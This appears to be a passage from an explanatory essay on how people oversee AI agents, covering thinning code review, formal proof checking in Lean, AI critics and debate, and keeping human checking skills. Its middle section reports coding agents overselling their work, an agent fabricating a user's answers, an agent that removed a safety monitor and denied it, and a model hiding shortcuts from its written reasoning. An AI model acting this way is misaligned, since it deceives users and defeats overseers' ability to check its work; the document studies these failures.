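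Reviewers can use AI to keep up, but they then also have to check its output. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their reviews, and 89% checked whether comments from AI reviewers were valid.

### Does a steady revert rate mean that nothing was lost?

Developers can revert, or undo, a change that causes trouble. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly even as human review became thinner. Reverts per developer rose to an estimated 1.4 times their earlier level, but total output per developer rose to an estimated 1.8 times.

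This is evidence against the worry that weaker human review quickly leads to broken software. If reviewers had been catching many serious errors, some of those they now missed should have led to reverts. Perhaps the agents wrote good code, the automated reviewers caught the worst mistakes, or human reviewers had never caught many. Any of these would make losing human review less harmful.

But developers revert a change only after someone notices a problem, and the payroll error would go unnoticed until the next public holiday. By then, other code might depend on the change, so the programmer would probably correct the calculation, which would count as a bug fix, instead of reverting the change. At the company, bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, much faster than total output. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether those fixes dealt with old errors or new ones.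 In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature, but two weeks is too short to reveal an error that appears only on holidays.

The revert rate is therefore evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but much weaker evidence about errors that accumulate slowly. He et al. reach a similar conclusion and add that they studied an unusually favorable case, a company with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects. The revert rate also doesn't show that people supervised the work as closely as before, and the review figures show that they didn't.

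### Relying on the agent's own account

The payroll programmer didn't see most of what the agent did and learned about it mainly from the agent's messages. A supervisor who relies on an agent's summary depends on the system they are supposed to check.

A coding agent's summary of its work is sometimes misleading. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for "overselling", in which an agent gives the user a materially better impression of its work than the record supports. Severe cases occurred in 1.8% of sessions in a public collection. At that rate, a developer who ran five sessions a day would encounter one about every 11 working days. An AI model rated the sessions and a second model challenged the severe ratings, so the figure depends partly on their judgment.

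In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview a user about how a product should work. The tool for asking questions was broken and returned 16 blank answers. Each time, the agent made up a specific choice and recorded it as the user's. It saved these choices in a file that other agents would treat as final. The user caught this by asking why they hadn't been asked any questions. A manager who had read only the file would not have known that the user was never asked.

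Asking the agent directly may not help a supervisor find an error. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed in October. An agent working on a routine coding task removed a safety monitor from a program, then falsely told the user that it hadn't. OpenAI said the agent's behavior might be an example of "benign" over-persistence, but that the company had no "satisfying explanation". One incident doesn't show how often agents give false denials, but it shows that an agent's answer is no substitute for checking the program.

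A supervisor who reads the reasoning an agent writes as it works can still miss shortcuts, which are ways of getting a good score without properly doing the task. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. According to Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), quoted at length in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), wording related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

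If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the beginning there were 126 at the end. The number mentioned in the reasoning would have fallen from about 89 to 80, while the number left out would have risen from about 11 to 46. Someone who counted only the mentions would have thought the model was improving.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline. The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model. Google treats the result as a reason not to penalize what models write in their reasoning. Written reasoning can still reveal shortcuts, since even at the end the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of those it took. But a supervisor can't assume that a model took no shortcuts because its reasoning mentions none.

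The payroll programmer can enter a 36-hour holiday week into the software and see whether it pays overtime, without needing to know why the agent went wrong. That check doesn't depend on the agent's plan, summary or reasoning, but someone has to think of trying a holiday week.

### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues combine several of these problems into a broader argument that "oversight degrades the overseer":

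1. Nobody can list in advance everything a flexible agent might do, so testing can't replace supervision while it works.
2. Users have to pursue their own goals while also judging the agent's actions, which come faster than they can follow.
3. They cope by approving automatically and using shortcuts, and so become passive observers who have less idea of what is happening.
4. With less practice at the work itself, they may also lose the skills they need to judge it, as Bainbridge warned about plant operators.
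5. They are therefore least prepared in the rare, difficult cases where supervision matters most.

Mitchell and colleagues add that developers could make the problem worse through training, though they don't show that this has happened. An alert user might reject a poor plan that a tired user would accept. If developers treat approval from either user as a sign of success, they could train agents to produce confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to approve.

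The claims about attention have better support than the claim about skill. Approval fatigue and loss of situation awareness can affect someone whose skills are intact, and a rested supervisor may do much better the next day. Evidence that AI use erodes existing skills is mixed, with conflicting results from studies of colonoscopy. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, but that is weak evidence about whether a programmer who reviews agents' code all day gets worse at reviewing code.

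They answer three objections, one of which is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person must authorize. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to keep up. The developers in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues did adapt. They split work into small pieces, which made it easier to check, but they also treated plans as proof of what the agent had done, which made it easier to skip checking.

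Better explanations, logs and interfaces seem unlikely to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with those who expect them to, but argue that explanations can increase unwarranted trust and that no interface fully prevents fatigue after a long session. The payroll programmer had a plan, a summary and a full record of the changes, but no time or reason to study them.

The last objection is that human oversight will become unnecessary as AI systems improve and follow people's intentions more closely. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this would require advances nobody has yet demonstrated. They also point out that training on users' preferences can reward agreeable, confident answers that discourage scrutiny.

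Their reply doesn't address a weaker form of the objection. Suppose an agent makes 50 serious errors in 1,000 changes and reviewers catch 80% of them, leaving 10. A better agent makes only 10, but reviewers have become complacent and catch just 30%, leaving 7. The software is safer even though supervision is much worse. Even if the reviewers caught nothing, the software would have no more serious errors than before.

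This comparison assumes that all errors do equal harm. If the better agent eliminates mostly trivial mistakes, the few that reviewers still miss could do more harm than the many they used to miss. A decline in supervision alone doesn't show that people are worse off, because that also depends on whether agents improve faster than supervision declines and on which errors remain.

### What helps, and what it costs

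One remedy, called cognitive forcing, makes people think for themselves before they can accept an AI system's advice. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested it with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Their designs made people decide before seeing the advice, wait for it, or ask for it. People using these designs followed wrong advice less often than people who got the advice with an explanation, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. A company that wants satisfied users therefore has a reason to leave them out.

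The participants made one-off decisions about the ingredients of meals, which is very different from supervising an agent over hundreds of steps. Later research supports using the technique with agents only indirectly. For example, Wu and colleagues found that people who worked alone for longer also improved more at puzzles. The randomized trial that Trattner proposes would be a better test of lasting benefits.

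In the payroll case, before reading the agent's plan and tests, the programmer could write down that a baker who works 36 hours in a holiday week should get no overtime. This would take a minute or two, and the agent's figure of 44 hours would stand out. But if the programmer had to do this for all 30 permission requests, they would probably start filling in answers without thinking.

Friction should therefore be added where mistakes would do serious harm. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend cognitive forcing for high-impact actions. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting an agent take minor actions within set limits, grouping related changes for review, and stopping the agent for explicit verification before any consequential action. Under this scheme, the agent could open files without asking but would have to stop before changing how the software calculates pay.

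Choosing what to review can matter more than reviewing faster. At the company studied by He and colleagues, reviewers commented on about 65 of every 310 pull requests. Suppose 31 of those 310 affected people's pay. If reviewers chose at random, they would comment on only six or seven of the 31. If they reviewed those first, they could cover all 31 and still have time for 34 others. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes can go through without human review, and keeping track of code that people no longer read. But someone could label a change as routine when it isn't. For example, a request to fix a display problem on a pay slip could lead an agent to edit the calculation behind it.

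Breaks and rotation deal with tiredness more directly. Mitchell and colleagues suggest splitting long jobs into shifts and moving reviewers between tasks, or between doing the same task with and without AI. These measures don't rely on tired people to notice that they are tired. But a new reviewer has to learn what the last one already knew, and may miss a problem that only shows up over several changes. A small company may have only one person who understands payroll, and so nobody to take over the review.

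Managers can check whether reviewers are paying attention by planting known errors in the agent's work. Mitchell and colleagues propose using missed errors to trigger a break, a rotation or more training. A few planted errors give only a rough measure, though. If a reviewer finds six out of ten, their true detection rate could plausibly be from about 26% to 88%. Someone also has to remove the planted errors before the software reaches customers. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, that managers could use the results to judge performance, and that reviewers may learn to do well on the measure without supervising any better.

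They also recommend removing productivity targets that discourage careful checking. The company that doubled its output had measured success by the number of pull requests its developers merged. A reviewer who spent an hour checking holiday pay would have slowed the merging, and finding the error would not have raised the count.

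## Can checking be handed to software or to other AI systems?

Software can keep checking an agent's work after human reviewers run out of time and attention. If a program or a second AI system could find the mistakes, people might not have to read most of the work.

Checking can plausibly be handed to software or to other AI systems because an answer can be much easier to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 × 97 works. A checker can therefore be far less capable than the system it checks. But this depends on the answer coming with something easy to check. If an AI system reports, correctly, that 8,053 has no such factors, the user has nothing to multiply and must either repeat the search or trust the system.

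### Where checking is cheap

Mathematical proofs suit automatic checking best, because every step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. Code with good tests comes next, because a computer can run hundreds of tests in seconds and repeat them after every change. But a test is reliable only if its expected answer is correct, and the payroll agent's own test had the wrong expected total.

Advice is much harder to check. Suppose the bakery owner asks an AI system whether to open a second shop, opens one, and closes it three years later. The advice may still have been reasonable, and the owner will never learn what would have happened otherwise. Research judgment has the same problem, since nobody can test whether a question deserves five years of work.

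Many claims in long reports are easy to check individually, but checking them all takes too long. At four minutes each, 300 claims would take 20 hours. If ten of them are wrong and a reader checks 30 at random, the reader will miss all ten about a third of the time. Even checking every claim wouldn't reveal what the report left out.

### How a proof checker works

A formal proof spells out every step of an argument, down to the basic rules of logic, so that a computer can check it. Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013, is the most popular program for this among mathematicians, according to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. It works roughly like this:

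1. A person or an AI system writes the statement to be proved in Lean's programming language.
2. They write a proof, often as short commands such as "split this into two cases" or "use this earlier theorem".
3. Lean expands the commands into a complete proof.
4. The kernel, a small program at Lean's core, checks the complete proof and rejects it if any step breaks the rules.

Lean treats a statement as a type, which is a category like "whole number" or "list", and a proof as an object of that type. Checking a proof is then much like checking that a program hasn't put a word where a number belongs. Lean's kernel, which does the checking, needs no information about where the proof came from or why anyone would believe it.

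A proof checker suits AI systems that make things up because, as Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction*, it will reject an invalid proof and the agent can try again. Kleppmann would rather have AI prove that its code is correct than have people review the code.

Formal proofs in Lean can build on a shared library called Mathlib, which has nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions. Writing formal proofs used to take a lot of work. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took months to verify by hand, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. In 2026, Claude produced a 13-million-line formal proof of the theorem in 11 days.

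### Proving the wrong thing

Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor write in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* that a "Lean certificate says that a conclusion follows from the assumptions." The certificate doesn't guarantee that the statement means what its readers think. With software, the statement to be proved is a specification, a precise description of what the program should do, and someone has to judge whether it describes what people want.

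Suppose a company asks an AI agent for a program that sorts a list of numbers, along with a proof that it works. The specification requires only that no number in the output be larger than the one after it. A program that always returns an empty list would be useless, but the agent could still give a valid proof that it meets the specification, because an empty list contains no numbers in the wrong order.

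Stricter specifications rule out some bad programs but let others through:

| What the specification requires | A bad program that meets it | Its output for 3, 1, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The output is in order | Returns an empty list | (nothing) |
| It is also as long as the input | Returns that many zeros | 0, 0, 0 |
| It also contains only numbers from the input | Repeats the smallest number | 1, 1, 1 |
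| It also contains each number as often as the input does | None: the output must be 1, 3, 3 | – |

Anyone who ran one of these bad programs on 3, 1, 3 would see at once that something was wrong. Trying examples works well alongside a proof, because it is a good way to catch a bad specification, and the proof covers the millions of inputs that nobody tries.

Few specifications are as simple as the one for sorting. Someone might specify that the payroll software must pay overtime for every *credited* hour above 40, although the law counts only hours *worked*. An agent could then prove that the program with the holiday error meets the specification, and no proof checker could detect from the code that the specification is wrong.

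Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes a mistake of this sort in the trusted base, the part that people have to get right because the checker takes it as given. The mistake weakened one of the theorems. Claude proved the stronger version from the company's paper, though the weaker one would have been easier. That was lucky, since the checker would have accepted either. The company found most of the problems only after building a tool to help people audit the work.

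### Proofs about 123 software libraries

Anthropic and a partner, Theorem, have tried formal verification on a much larger scale. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reports that Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. In some cases Claude found and fixed bugs before it could prove anything. For comparison, people once spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system.

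Claude proved less than the full correctness of these libraries. One result concerns a library for RISC-V, a family of processor designs. It shows that test programs built from the library can't crash with a memory error (reading or writing memory they shouldn't), as long as they run as a single thread, doing one thing at a time, and the input is below a set size. The proof doesn't cover programs that use the library in ways the test programs don't, and it doesn't show that the library computes the right answers.

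These results are still valuable, because attackers often exploit memory errors and ordinary testing can easily miss them. A proof covers every input within its limits, including ones an attacker might invent. But a user who hears that a library is "formally verified" needs to know which property Claude proved and under what conditions. If Claude fixed a bug first, the proof protects only people who install the fixed version.

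### What does "checked in Lean" establish?

Mathematicians had to answer the same question about hundreds of theorems in October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 AI-generated papers. About 45% of them came with some Lean code. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives four questions to ask about such code:

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem in the paper?
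2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors?
3. Does the code prove that statement and not a different one?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

Lean code can be valid throughout and still not state the paper's main theorem. Buzzard counted 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, and in about 38 of them, or 13%, the main theorem was missing from the code. OpenAI had never claimed that it was there. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary.

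A statement can also be subtly wrong. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ if a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is a whole number of at least 3. Buzzard shows two lines of Lean that appear to state the theorem but let a, b and c be any natural number, which in Lean includes 0. The statement is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake would do little harm, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous, as with the specification that let a sorting program return an empty list.

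An expert can read those two lines in a minute, but some statements are far longer. Axiom, an AI company, announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famous theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. That makes sense, since most errors in the definitions would probably make the theorem false, and therefore unprovable. But a proof wouldn't reveal an error that made the theorem weaker.

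The kernel can have faults too. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) noted that past bugs in Lean had allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and thought a sufficiently motivated AI system could almost certainly exploit such a bug. But he saw no sign that one had. None of the AI results with Lean certificates had needed a retraction, while several without them had.

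The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 passed all four tests. The hypothesis implies that prime numbers are spread about as evenly as if they had been placed at random. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude in about 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers checked the code within a day. The volunteers didn't have to trust a new statement of the hypothesis, because experts had already vetted the one in Mathlib. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly Mathlib's statement.

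Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, as long as ordinary set theory is sound. A bug in one program is therefore very unlikely to explain the result. Few mathematicians could repeat the whole check on their own computers, though. Buzzard couldn't compile Anthropic's somewhat shorter proof of Fermat's Last Theorem without running out of memory until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

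### When the written proof and the Lean proof differ

When a result comes with both a written proof and a Lean proof, people may assume that checking one checks the other. In September 2026 OpenAI released both for a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The result is that a flow that starts out smooth and is driven by a smooth outside force can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time.

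*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. It also argues that faithful translation by AI is, in general, harder than any computational problem, including ones no computer program can solve. That rules out a method guaranteed to work on every text, but an expert can still compare one written argument with its translation.

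The theorem still holds despite the mismatch, because the Lean proof establishes it by itself. But a mathematician who reads the written version to learn why fluids blow up may be studying an argument that nobody has checked.

### What do mathematicians know when nobody understands the proof?

Five days before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, the mathematician Terence Tao worried that a mainly AI-generated solution could settle the question in a way that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances" (Tao, 2026). He wrote that the problem had little direct practical importance, since engineers and weather forecasters already knew from experience how well their simulations worked. Its value lay largely in the advances that solving it might inspire.

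*After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) explains the worry by distinguishing two notions of proof. A machine can check a *logical* proof without understanding it. An *intelligible* proof gives people ideas they can grasp, explain to each other and use elsewhere. The two used to go together, because nobody could write a very long logical proof without first understanding why the theorem was true. AI can now produce a logical proof that isn't intelligible. De Toffoli and Duede conclude that OpenAI had answered the Navier–Stokes question but hadn't really solved the problem.

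A related result shows what they think is missing. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster proved blowup with a smooth outside force for several other fluid equations, with significant AI input and a Lean proof. Buckmaster explained some of the key ideas to Tao over the phone, and Tao (2026) could then summarize the strategy in a few sentences. It repeatedly adds small, rapid ripples to a flow, and the slower parts of the flow amplify each set of ripples until it dominates, just as the next set is added. A mathematician who hears this can start thinking about where else the strategy might work, which they couldn't do if they were told only that the code compiles.

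OpenAI's October proof of the Unique Games Conjecture was harder to learn from. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, no fast algorithm can get even slightly closer to the best answer than a standard method does. This assumes, as most researchers do, that some problems are too hard to solve quickly. The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that humans seemed to have understood almost none of OpenAI's new proofs so far. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, described the proof's main construction as "some alien craziness" and told him the paper was impossible to read without AI help.

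Moshkovitz got further by asking an OpenAI model what one part of the construction achieved. The model answered by combining claims from all over the paper. A post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) reports that another reader asked Claude for a clearer version of the proof and got one. These readers depended on one AI system to explain what another had written. An explanation can be wrong even when the proof is right, but an expert who understands the explanation can check it.

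De Toffoli and Duede seem right that a certificate doesn't supply understanding, but they underrate its usefulness. Mathematicians have proved many theorems of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then...". A certified proof of the hypothesis would remove the "if" from all of them, even if nobody understood the proof for ten years. Insight without complete proofs can also hold back a field. De Toffoli and Duede describe a case in which a mathematician published a major insight with incomplete proofs, which made it hard for others to build on. A field can use a certified theorem without knowing why it is true, as long as nobody mistakes the certificate for an explanation.

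Filippo Nuccio, a mathematician who helps maintain Mathlib, disputes such a sharp contrast between formal proof and understanding. In *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he argues that people understand mathematics better by formalizing it. That seems true of the person who works out the definitions and finds the gaps, but it is less reassuring when an AI system does the formalizing.

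In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome a large formalization effort but warn that a rushed one would probably do lasting damage. Badly chosen definitions could cause such damage, since later proofs build on them. For now, people and AI often divide the work. In *AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026), mathematicians wrote and audited the formal statements of 341 theorems, then left AI systems to produce the Lean proofs and any missing definitions and intermediate results.

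### Who will do the understanding?

On November 20, the day Alpöge released the Riemann proof, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranked it and two other new AI-assisted results by how "digested" each was. A proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, came with a version people could read. A proof about the Navier–Stokes equations with no outside force had a clear strategy but still needed a properly written paper. The Riemann proof existed only as Lean code. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages, which would take a mathematician almost seven years to read at 100 pages a day.

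Digesting a proof means finding the few ideas that matter, and Aaronson expects this to take years for the Riemann proof. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) think this work will become a larger part of a mathematician's job. They want universities to hire people for their understanding and judgment, assessed through talks, discussions and oral exams as well as published papers.

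Many of the people who might do this work are thinking of leaving. In October 2026, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff of MIT published *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs in mathematics at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics. Almost all the respondents answered before OpenAI's October release, and all answered before the Riemann proof.

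Romero's *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (2026) quotes the survey question, which asked about "the probability of you continuing in academic math". That probability can fall because people no longer want to stay or because they don't expect to find a job, and both seem to be happening. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026) reports that more than three-quarters of respondents said the pace of AI was reducing their motivation for research. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* reports that 76.3% expected it to be harder to get an academic post.

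DeepTech also reports that more than half of those who used AI in their research disliked using it. About 17% of all respondents paid $200 a month for the most expensive ChatGPT subscription, which DeepTech attributes mostly to a fear of falling behind in publishing.

The survey began as a questionnaire for one department and spread from there, so people who were worried about AI may have been more likely to answer. Intentions are also a poor guide to how many will leave. But even if far fewer leave, the loss would matter, because understanding these proofs takes years of training. *Following the "mathocalypse," mathematicians consider the future* (Chu, 2026) quotes Buckmaster as saying that "for math to be important, it has to have human understanding". If too few people train to understand the proofs, mathematicians will have more and more theorems that they can use but not explain.

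### AI systems that help people check

No tool like Lean exists for most work, such as legal memos, summaries of patients' histories or marketing plans. Researchers have therefore looked for ways AI could help people judge work they couldn't judge alone, an approach called scalable oversight.

The simplest method is *critique*, where one AI system looks for faults in another's work and a person decides whether the faults are real. In the payroll case, a critic could have pointed to the faulty line, so that the programmer only had to judge that line instead of searching all 400.

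In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write critiques of AI-written code. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time, and the model caught more bugs than people paid to review the code. But it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone and raised fewer false alarms.

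A critic can save reviewers a great deal of time, even though they have to check its false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 changes contain a serious error, and a critic flags 16 of them along with 49 (5%) of the 980 good changes. Reviewers then have 65 changes to examine instead of 1,000, and about a quarter of the warnings are real. They can find the other four errors only by also examining some of the changes that the critic passed.

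Critics can also help people check long mathematical arguments quickly. On the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres reports that another mathematician had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. Such reports are only useful if someone can tell which of the possible problems are serious.

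In a *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker model decides who is right. Researchers hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), with questions about stories that the judges weren't allowed to read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and possible answers. The debaters could quote the story, and software confirmed that the quotations were genuine. That probably helped a lot, because it gave judges some evidence that didn't depend on either debater's honesty.

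In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues asked people to judge more contentious claims, about COVID-19, after hearing either a single AI adviser or two arguing opposite sides. Debate improved accuracy by about 10% overall compared with a single adviser, and helped people with mainstream beliefs more than skeptics.

Experiments of this kind need a way to find out whether the judges were right. Samuel Bowman and colleagues used an early version of the usual method in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). They chose questions that a model could answer better than their participants could, but that experts could answer reliably. The participants could question the model, which was often wrong, before answering. Participants who did so outperformed both the model alone and people without it, despite having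 no special training and using an ordinary chatbot. The models are now obsolete, but the design is still useful because researchers can use the experts' answers to measure how often the non-experts were wrong.

The method's main limitation is that it works only on questions that somebody can already answer, while supervisors most need help with questions that nobody can. The people who judged Khan and colleagues' debates were also given questions about stories, with known right answers. Whether to open a second shop has no known right answer, and a judge might just pick the side that argued better.

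### Do these checks end the chain of dependence?

Hardwig argued that a chain of appeals to authority has to end with a person who has the evidence. For now, the chain behind the Riemann proof ends with a short statement that experts have read and a complete proof that anyone with a big enough computer can recheck, rather than with a person who understands the whole argument. People no longer need to trust Claude, Alpöge or Anthropic. They still have to trust the checkers, the hardware and whoever vetted the statement, but several independent groups can test all of these.

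An AI critic that simply approves a piece of work gives the user another report to trust, and the critic may make the same mistakes as the system it checked. A third system could check the critic, but it would need checking too. If the user relied on a chain of five such reports, each with a 95% chance of being correct, and their errors were independent, all five would be correct only 77% of the time.

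In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues studied chains in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. They used results from simple games to estimate how often the best such chain would succeed when the strongest model was 400 points above the first overseer on a chess-style rating scale. The estimate was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia (a game about spotting hidden enemies) and 10.0% for finding sabotage hidden in code. These are projections from artificial games, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere, but they give little reason to rely on a chain of AI overseers alone.

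The chain gets shorter when a critic returns something the user can check directly. If the bakery owner asks a second AI system to review the payroll program and it replies "no errors found", the owner has only another opinion. If it replies "enter a week with 36 hours of work and a paid holiday", the owner can try it and see the mistake.

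## How much unaided checking ability should people keep?

The holiday-week test works only if the bakery owner knows that a baker who worked 36 hours shouldn't get overtime. Someone has to remember that rule or know where to look it up. But people would waste a lot of time keeping up every skill that AI had taken over, and for some skills it makes sense to keep almost nothing.

### The case for letting skills go

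Mental arithmetic is the obvious example of a skill that few people miss. Most adults can't divide 4,187 by 23 in their heads, and many would struggle on paper, but they can spend the time it would take on something more useful. An accountant who insisted on adding up long columns by hand would be slower and make more mistakes than a colleague with a spreadsheet.

Giving up arithmetic is safe because calculators are dependable, their failures do little harm, and recovery is quick. A calculator almost never gives a wrong answer to what someone typed. If the battery dies, the user usually loses a few minutes and can use the calculator on their phone. One of these advantages can be enough on its own. For example, even if a tool breaks every week, people don't need to keep up the skill it replaces if the work can wait for the repair.

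Even with calculators, people need some feel for numbers. Someone who means to multiply 12 by 15 but types 12 × 150 gets 1,800, and has to notice that this is far too large. Learning to notice such errors takes much less practice than learning long division.

Payroll software is a harder case. Suppose an AI system checks every change to the software, and its programmers no longer think about overtime law. If the checker goes down on Thursday and an urgent fix has to go out before wages are paid on Friday, mistakes will be expensive and nobody can learn the law overnight. If the fix can wait, last week's version can still run payroll, and the programmers need hardly any checking skill of their own.

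In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) ask how much skill an organization needs when it can't wait. They accept that it may need none if it has another good checker, can safely delay the decision, or can bring in an expert in time. They don't claim that people should do as much of the work as possible.

### Measuring the ability to detect errors

A measure of checking skill has to count false alarms as well as the errors people catch. Gan and Gan use the sensitivity index d′ ("d prime"), a standard measure in psychology:

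d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of errors that the reviewer catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good changes that the reviewer rejects. The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.282 and z(5%) is −1.645.

A reviewer who catches 50% of errors with a 5% false-alarm rate has a d′ of 1.645 (0 + 1.645). Catching 90% with the same false-alarm rate requires a d′ of about 2.93 (1.282 + 1.645). Someone who rejects half of all changes at random has a d′ of zero.

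The index also separates skill from caution. If a reviewer with a d′ of 1.645 becomes more suspicious and starts rejecting 20% of good changes, they will catch 78.9% of errors instead of 50%, without getting any better at telling good changes from bad ones.

### How the model works

Gan and Gan's model has five parts:

1. Evidence about an error comes from basic checks that anyone can do, from human expertise, and from an automated checker. If these sources are independent, their squared d′ values add up.
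2. Expertise fades. In the simulation, 15% of it disappears each period unless people replace it. (A period could be a month or a year.)
3. Practice and training replace lost expertise, but they cost money and don't help until the next period.
4. The checker sometimes stops working. In the simulation it is unavailable 20% of the time, and an interruption lasts about eight periods on average.
5. The organization knows all this and chooses the amount of practice and training that minimizes its total cost, including the harm from errors it misses.

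For example, if a team with a d′ of 1.645 adds a checker with a d′ of 2.5, the squares of the two values (2.71 and 6.25) sum to 8.96, and the combined d′ is the square root of that, 2.993. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the team catches 50% of errors alone and 91.1% with the checker.

The same skill adds much less when the checker is very good. In the simulation, that team's expertise raises detection from about 47% to 72% with the weakest checker, but only from 99.1% to 99.6% with the strongest. An organization that gets a better checker therefore has less reason to pay for expertise while the checker works. But if the checker fails, the team's expertise raises detection from 12.6%, the rate for untrained people, to 50%.

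### What happens when a very good checker fails

Gan and Gan simulated three organizations that differed only in the quality of their checkers. Each checker worked for a long time and then failed:

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
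| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organization with the strongest checker does best while the checker works and worst when it fails. This organization still does a little training, but no routine practice. It foresees the loss of skill and bears the full loss from every missed error, yet still expects to lose less overall by letting most of the skill go, so complacency doesn't explain its choice.

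These results come from a simulation, not from measurements of real companies. Gan and Gan chose the costs, the rate of skill loss and the frequency of interruptions to illustrate the mechanism. The results show that a better checker can leave people much less prepared for when it fails, but not how often this happens.

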